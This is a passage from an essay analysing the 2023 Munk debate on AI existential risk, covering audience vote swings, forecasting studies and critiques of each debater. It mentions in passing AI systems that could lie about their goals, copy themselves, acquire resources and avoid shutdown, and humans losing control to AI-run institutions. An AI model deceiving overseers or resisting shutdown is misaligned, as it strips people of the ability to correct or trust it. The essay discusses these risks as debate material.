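What debaters do on stage seems to affect the swing in such debates a little. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, from 2016, Justine Zhang and colleagues analysed transcripts of 108 debates from Intelligence Squared, an American series whose audiences also vote before and after. The winners tended to take up their opponents' points during the discussion, while the losers concentrated more on their own. From patterns like this, the researchers could predict the winner somewhat better than chance. They could not have done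 so if swings depended only on who voted and which side started out behind. But a single small swing is too crude a measure to detect the debaters' influence.

### What did the 92% mean?

The share of the audience who said they were open to changing their minds was a poor guide to how far the vote moved. In the AI debate, 92% said they were open, and the vote swung 3 points. In the media debate, 82% did, and it swung 19 points. More than half did when Bannon debated Frum, and the vote didn't move. Three debates are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the vote can barely change even when most of the audience say they are open to changing their minds.

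The question was also ambiguous, because it could be read as asking whether people were willing to change their minds or whether they expected to. Von Wendt wrote that he would have counted himself among the 8% who were not prepared to change their minds, and a commenter was appalled that anyone would say so on a forum devoted to clear thinking. Von Wendt explained that he meant only that he didn't expect to change his mind, since he already knew the four debaters' positions, but that he might well have done so if one of the Con speakers had told him something astonishing that he could verify. The people in the hall may have disagreed just as much about what the question meant. Those who thought it was about willingness had an obvious reason to say yes, because few people like to think of themselves as closed-minded.

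Even a forecast of change doesn't imply a swing. Suppose a woman is 70% sure that AI poses an existential threat. She thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that the Con team will reduce her confidence to 40%. If she is being consistent, she must also think that the debate will otherwise make her more confident, and the two possibilities have to average out to her present view:

0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 80% = 70%

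If an audience member expected the debate to lower her confidence to 50% on average, she would have no reason to wait for it before lowering her confidence. An audience of people who reason this way could therefore be completely open to changing their minds and still show no predictable movement in either direction. The 92% who said they were open to changing their minds are good evidence that people wanted to hear the arguments, or at least to seem as if they did, but that figure doesn't make the 3-point shift surprising.

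### Is the public any easier to persuade?

The audience's views can't be taken as the public's, because the people in the hall had paid to spend an evening in Toronto listening to four professors discuss AI. Taibbi (2023), in *After Debate Loss Last Year, the Mainstream Press Hasn't Learned Much*, described the crowd at his own Munk debate as "solidly upscale-Toronto-intellectual", though he had an interest in making his victory seem surprising.

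The audience's opening vote was fairly close to public opinion in the United States. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of American adults in May 2023, 61% said that AI posed risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, 73% agreed, compared with 67% in the hall. The questions differed, and it is easier to agree that AI poses risks to humanity than that it poses an existential threat. But the poll makes it unlikely that the organisers had simply filled the hall with people unusually afraid of AI.

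Surveys over several years show larger shifts in opinion than the one in Toronto. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% in August 2023, and was 50% in 2025. Pew's question covers worries about jobs and privacy as well as extinction, so it doesn't measure support for the resolution. But the results suggest that views on AI can shift a lot within months when the subject is constantly in the news, and that they had settled by 2025. The Toronto audience voted during the period of rapid change, which is another reason to suspect that many of them were not firmly committed to their opinions.

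Unlike polls, the experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi can show what caused a change in opinion. Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about it, at least for a few minutes.

This doesn't conflict with the result in Toronto, because the participants saw no rebuttal to the headlines before giving their views. In the debate, LeCun and Mitchell responded to each warning from Bengio and Tegmark. If each side persuaded similar numbers of people, the overall vote would change very little. We can't tell whether this happened or whether most of the audience ignored both teams, because either would produce nearly the same vote.

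An experiment could test whether the arguments failed to persuade people or persuaded them in opposite directions. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch only the Pro speeches, only the Con speeches, the whole debate, or something unrelated. They would ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, and ask again a month later. If people who watched only one team changed their estimates a lot and people who watched the whole debate hardly changed theirs, the arguments were effective but cancelled each other out.

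### Eight weeks instead of 90 minutes

Perhaps one evening is too short to change many minds. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to read, discuss and question one another's views over eight weeks. It published the results the next year as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The groups moved slightly closer, but the worried group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

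If the worried group and the sceptics had voted on the Munk resolution before and after, the organisers would probably have announced a draw. Assuming that a danger has to reach 1% to count as a threat, someone at the worried group's median would have voted yes both times, and someone at the sceptics' median would have voted no both times. The votes would not have shown that the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%.

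The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups closer. One of the best candidates was a finding by an organisation such as METR that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. So the groups were divided more by their different expectations about how quickly the world changes and how much evidence an unusual prediction needs than by some fact that one of them had overlooked.

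This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle the matter by debate, but the public may be easier to persuade. The institute deliberately chose people who disagreed, and most of them had thought carefully about their views or about forecasting in general. Someone who first heard of the problem that spring has far fewer settled opinions to give up, which also means that the next good speaker may change that person's mind back.

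The two groups were much closer when the institute asked about very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, including ones short of extinction. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance and the median worried participant 40%. Many sceptics evidently thought AI was less likely to cause a disaster this century than over the longer term. The Toronto resolution set no time limit, so such a sceptic could have voted no if thinking of the years to 2100 and yes if thinking of the next 1,000 years.

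## How did viewers and the debaters judge the debate?

Many of the people who reviewed the debate in detail already feared superhuman AI and wanted the Pro team to win, but they were often hard on the team. Karl von Wendt, who called himself heavily biased, had expected the team to easily beat two opponents he hadn't taken very seriously. He wrote *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* to work out what had gone wrong. Several of the most useful replies came from readers who didn't share his fears.

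### Complaints about the Pro team

Tim Scarfe and David Foster, who discussed the debate on a podcast, thought Bengio was only speculating when he said machines would want to preserve themselves, and that Tegmark gave no credible account of how AI would drive people extinct. In a comment on Steven Byrnes's post about the debate, a viewer who took the danger seriously similarly complained that Bengio and Tegmark had given a vague, watered-down version of the argument instead of a step-by-step scenario the audience could picture.

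People who fear AI often avoid detailed scenarios because opponents can dispute the details. They sometimes compare the problem to chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. But the beginner is sure because grandmasters have beaten so many beginners, and superhuman AI has no such record. Another commenter told Byrnes that it sounds unconvincing to say the AI will find a way because it's really smart.

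Byrnes replied with the outline he uses in debates. He argued that researchers are on a path to machines that can do everything people do, only faster, and that can copy themselves. Nobody has a good way to find out whether such machines care about our interests, he said, since a machine that didn't could lie. If the world eventually contains billions of them, we should at least consider extinction possible. The commenter called this the most convincing form of the argument, but doubted that people could build billions of these machines without first making them safe enough not to wipe us out.

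The complaint is fair about extinction but less fair about losing control. Tegmark described steps by which humans could lose control, from companies run by AI to armies and governments. A permanent loss of control could also be an existential catastrophe under the definition Griffiths read out.

Tegmark got the worst reviews of the four debaters. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a self-described AI doom sceptic wrote that Tegmark relied too much on unsupported speculation and appeals to authority, and didn't really answer his opponents in his rebuttal. The sceptic also said Tegmark used "alignment" and "safety" in ways an outsider might not follow.

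An appeal to authority can be reasonable when listeners can't judge the technical questions themselves, and most people in the hall couldn't. But Bengio and LeCun, who had shared a prize for the same body of work, argued opposite sides. The audience could learn that experts disagreed, but not which of them was right.

The sceptic was also annoyed that Tegmark kept asking for probabilities, and called this "barely an argument". That is true, but the questions were good. If LeCun and Mitchell had each given a probability and a time period, the audience could have seen how much of the dispute was about AI and how much was about the word "threat".

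Some viewers thought the Pro team had missed easy points, most of all by failing to tell Mitchell that a machine could understand our wishes without caring about them. One of von Wendt's commenters also offered a reply to the charge of science fiction, "You mean, like, nuclear weapons in the 1930s?" H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone used one. The audience would probably have liked the reply, though many other machines in novels of that period were never built.

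### Complaints about the Con team

Von Wendt thought LeCun and Mitchell relied on heuristics, or rules of thumb. The main one was that people have always feared new technology and things have turned out well, so there is no need to be afraid now. He used the sunrise to show how a rule of thumb differs from an explanation. "The sun will rise in the east tomorrow because it always has" is a rule of thumb, while an explanation would mention that the Earth rotates and that reversing this would take an enormous force. He considered rules of thumb unreliable in unusual situations, and he thought AI was one.

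The doom sceptic replied that Tegmark had done the same thing when he traced the growth of weapons from sticks to bombs. Von Wendt denied this, because Tegmark hadn't rested his conclusion on that history. The sceptic preferred to call all of it evidence and ask how strong each piece was. This is a better approach, because the two teams were arguing partly about whether AI is an unusual case.

The history of false alarms is decent evidence that people exaggerate the dangers of new technology. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be alive to look back on a technology that had killed everyone. Nobody can tell from humanity's survival so far whether it was due to caution or luck.

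Von Wendt also found Mitchell dismissive, even arrogant, for calling the fears of people like Bengio and Hinton ungrounded speculation. The sceptic thought it was fine to call an argument baseless if you explained why, and pointed out that Mitchell had. Von Wendt considered her reasons weak, but that is a separate criticism from being dismissive.

His claim that neither LeCun nor Mitchell seemed familiar with standard ideas in AI safety was wrong about Mitchell. Byrnes, who thought she was mistaken about the risk, told one of his commenters that she definitely knew the orthogonality thesis and had written about such ideas in Quanta Magazine. In that 2022 article, she questioned whether intelligence can be separated from goals and values as neatly as the thesis implies.

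LeCun had a better reception than von Wendt expected, but Scarfe and Foster found him too general. They wanted him to say exactly what existing systems couldn't do and why superhuman AI wasn't near. The doom sceptic thought LeCun had argued well but might have misled the audience by not admitting that his plan for controllable AI was speculative. LeCun had been franker about this with Griffiths before the debate.

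Scarfe and Foster strongly agreed with Mitchell and concluded that nobody had made a credible case that today's AI is an existential threat. They were right, but Bengio and Tegmark weren't trying to make that case. The resolution was about AI research and development, which includes what researchers build next.

### Can two incompatible reasons support one vote?

Von Wendt noted that LeCun and Mitchell directly contradicted each other about superhuman AI. LeCun expected machines to become smarter than people and trusted engineers to control them, while Mitchell thought such machines were too remote to take seriously.

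Mitchell and LeCun didn't have to agree with each other to make a good case for voting no. Superhuman AI can cause a catastrophe only if people build it and then fail to control it, so the no side only had to be right that one of these wouldn't happen.

Suppose a voter gives Mitchell a 90% chance of being right that superhuman AI won't arrive in the period he cares about. If she is wrong, he gives LeCun a 90% chance of being right that people will keep it under control:

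risk = 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

With only one of these reasons, the risk could be as high as 10%. LeCun's argument still applies if Mitchell is wrong, so the two arguments together are much stronger than either alone.

The calculation understates the risk, though, because LeCun's optimism depended a lot on his own design. Suppose superhuman AI arrives early, and there is a 50% chance that someone builds it another way, for example by improving language models, which LeCun called intrinsically unsafe. If the chance of losing control is 10% with his design and 50% with any other, the average is 30%. Multiplying that by the 10% chance of early arrival gives a total risk of 3%. Byrnes understood Mitchell to think that LeCun's research would fail. If she is right, the voter should put even less weight on his safeguards.

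So the charge of contradiction doesn't defeat the Con team, but the split did weaken it somewhat. *Munk Debate on AI*, a viewer's retrospective from October 2025, says the evening would have been more interesting with a second Con speaker who agreed with LeCun that superhuman AI could easily be made safe. Mitchell could offer little help when Bengio and Tegmark attacked that claim, because she didn't think superhuman AI was coming.

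The Pro team had the opposite problem. Von Wendt's table of the debaters' positions lists the same answer for Bengio and Tegmark on nearly every question. Bengio put more emphasis on malicious use, and Tegmark on competition between people and machines. But a listener who rejected the idea that superhuman AI might be near would have found little else in either speaker's case to persuade them.

### Why the sceptics came across well

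Von Wendt thought the split between Mitchell and LeCun had helped the Con team. Mitchell dismissed the danger completely and the other two debaters were alarmed, so LeCun, who admitted that machines would one day outsmart us, looked moderate. Mitchell also did the attacking, which let LeCun stay out of it. Von Wendt added that anyone can follow the argument that people have always feared technology, while arguments about a machine's goals are hard to understand on first hearing.

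He concluded that the Pro team needed its own extremist and suggested pairing Bengio with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disliked the idea. One thought Yudkowsky would be a terrible choice for this kind of event and preferred Stuart Russell, who had already debated Mitchell. Another expected Yudkowsky to behave much as Mitchell had, but for the other side.

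The comments suggest that Bengio may already have had the advantage von Wendt saw in LeCun. The doom sceptic rated Tegmark poorly but thought Bengio the best of the four, because he stayed calm, stressed his own uncertainty and concentrated on people misusing AI. A LessWrong reader who thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best arguments wrote that he regretted Tegmark's invitation, but he still came away closer to Bengio's view. The Con speakers had told him only things he already believed. These are only two viewers, but both were sceptics who responded well to the more cautious Pro speaker.

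Other viewers questioned the explanation. One thought Mitchell's confidence had helped her reputation, because most people take confidence as a good sign. Another pointed out that newspapers had covered the case for alarm in detail that spring and the case against it much less. People in the hall might therefore have shifted a little simply because they were hearing the sceptics' arguments for the first time.

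Von Wendt called his explanation highly speculative. He was also explaining a 6-point loss he had seen in the video. The official loss was 3 points, which may not reflect any persuasion.

### How the sides talked past each other

Byrnes listed five ways in which the debaters had missed each other's points. First, LeCun took into account people's efforts to prevent a disaster, while Bengio and Tegmark asked what would happen without those efforts. Byrnes compared this to fires, which rarely spread through a modern city. An outsider could call them a minor problem, but the head of the fire department has to treat them as very serious, because his department is part of the reason they look minor. Byrnes didn't think this mix-up had done much harm.

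He was more annoyed that everybody, including the moderator, kept drifting into how soon superhuman AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it, though the resolution mentioned neither. He also blamed his own side, because Bengio came very close to conceding that only people who expected superhuman AI within 20 years had reason to worry.

The debaters also shifted from whether the danger existed to what governments should do about it. Byrnes considered extinction from AI a very big problem but weakly opposed the recently proposed ban on large training runs, just as he thinks alcoholism is a big problem but doesn't want Prohibition back. A voter in the hall who disliked Tegmark's pause might have voted no for that reason alone, and that vote would not have shown how dangerous the voter thought AI was.

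Byrnes also complained that both teams chose arguments partly for the mood they created. He named none, but Mitchell's comparison with fears about vaccines and Tegmark's with tobacco companies may be examples. Each linked the opponents to people with a bad reputation, which could sway listeners who hadn't checked whether the comparison held. Byrnes ended his list with Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which he considered irrelevant.

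### What Byrnes thought LeCun and Mitchell believed

Byrnes thought he and LeCun disagreed mainly about a technical question, whether LeCun's rough plan for building human-level machines would produce ones that serve people. LeCun believed it would, but Byrnes thought the machines would pursue their own interests with no regard for people. In a reply to a commenter, Byrnes said LeCun's paper hardly treats this as a problem. As Byrnes read it, the paper mentions only in passing that one should of course choose objectives that make the machine kind and obedient, as if that were easy.

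If Byrnes is right about the design, LeCun's other arguments are weaker too, including his claim that good people with good AI would stop bad people. LeCun has publicly answered that a machine built this way can't break its guardrails.

He disagreed with Mitchell on several points. He thought she was far too confident that superhuman AI was more than 30 years away. Even if she was right, he thought 30 years was within the foreseeable future, since people discuss the climate of 2053, save for retirements that far off and plan cities over longer periods. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the question as beyond the foreseeable future, though planners can usually say much more about a future railway than anyone can about a future AI.

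Byrnes also divided common sense into knowledge of how things are, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and knowledge of how to behave, such as that you shouldn't murder your friend for his belongings. A capable sociopath has both, but the second doesn't motivate him. Byrnes expected AI to turn out like this unless researchers found new ways to prevent it.

Mitchell's observation that people acquire values as they acquire intelligence is a weak basis for predicting how machines will develop, even if the sociopath is a rare exception. Children have human brains and families who raise them, and developers train AI in a very different way.

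Finally, Byrnes thought Mitchell was asking for evidence that nobody could have. He imagined astronomers watching a fleet of alien spaceships come closer every year. They would have no tested mathematical model for calculating the chance that the aliens would wipe us out, yet it would be absurd to call the chance negligible. He is right that we don't need such a model to take a danger seriously. But the astronomers can see the fleet. Mitchell doubted that there was any comparable sign of danger from AI, and the example doesn't address that doubt.

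Byrnes and Mitchell had argued about some of this on Twitter. Mitchell answers the point about common sense more directly in her Quanta article than in anything she is known to have said on stage.

### Was the format to blame?

Some viewers thought a debate was the wrong way to approach the subject. Byrnes wrote that this kind of event is generally terrible for conveying substance or nuance. The doom sceptic made a similar point and found most of the arguments on all sides shallow. A speaker with six minutes does better to repeat one memorable line than to admit a complication, and may lose votes by conceding a good point.

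The resolution made the debate worse, because Tegmark's claim that the risk wasn't zero and LeCun's claim that it was negligible could both be true. *Munk Debate on AI* suggests debating instead whether to slow AI research down for the sake of humanity. The audience would then have voted explicitly on the policy question that Byrnes noticed the speakers drifting into. That would have been a better debate, though we would have learned less from it about whether the danger is real.

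Griffiths could have avoided much of the confusion Byrnes describes, without changing the format, by defining "existential" before the first vote and asking all four debaters for a probability and a time period. Still, von Wendt thought Griffiths moderated very professionally. Griffiths also seemed to him to believe in the threat, so the sceptics' good showing was hard to blame on the moderator.

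Von Wendt also wondered whether LeCun believed his own optimism or just had to express it as Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun has since left Meta and still defends the same AI design and the same view of the danger, which makes it less likely that he held them for his employer's sake. But his new company is built on that design, so he still has a financial interest in it. Tegmark ran an organisation that campaigned for a pause, which could raise a similar doubt about him. Byrnes assumed that all four debaters meant what they said, and invited readers to call him naive.

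Some people defended the debate. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it was a mistake to ask who had won. Until recently, the commenter argued, people had discussed extinction from AI on specialist websites and traded insults about it on Twitter. Now four scientists had debated it in a sold-out hall, with equal time for each side and a recording anyone could watch. The commenter added that it is harder to sneer at people to their faces. The doom sceptic criticised the format but thought everyone had been polite, and he called the evening a fine introduction for newcomers.

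This is the best case for the event. But one viewer complained that Tegmark and Mitchell kept interrupting. Another commenter pointed out that equal time makes a fringe opinion look as respectable as a common one, though that matters less here because neither team held a fringe opinion in 2023.

### What the debaters said and did afterwards

A commenter using Bengio's name responded to von Wendt's essay, calling it a "very good summary" and its analysis interesting. The commenter corrected the figure that von Wendt had mistaken for Bengio's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, but didn't dispute the suggestion that Bengio and Tegmark had failed to convince people.

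Bengio would clearly still vote yes. The title of his 2025 paper with colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, nearly restates the resolution, though his work at LawZero suggests he thinks people can still prevent the catastrophe.

Tegmark now wants more than the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. In October 2025 his Future of Life Institute published a statement, which Bengio signed, calling for a ban on developing superhuman AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

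LeCun hasn't changed his position on the resolution either. He still trusts objective-driven AI, his own design, and the accidents of 2026 gave him no reason to doubt it because they involved language models.

Mitchell's view is harder to pin down, because her best-known talks and articles since the debate deal more with what AI systems understand than with extinction. One viewer who looked up her interviews afterwards heard her say that an existential catastrophe was possible but a lower priority than other problems. That sounds milder than her speeches in Toronto, but she apparently told the audience there, too, that she couldn't claim the risk was zero. She doesn't seem to have announced any change of mind.
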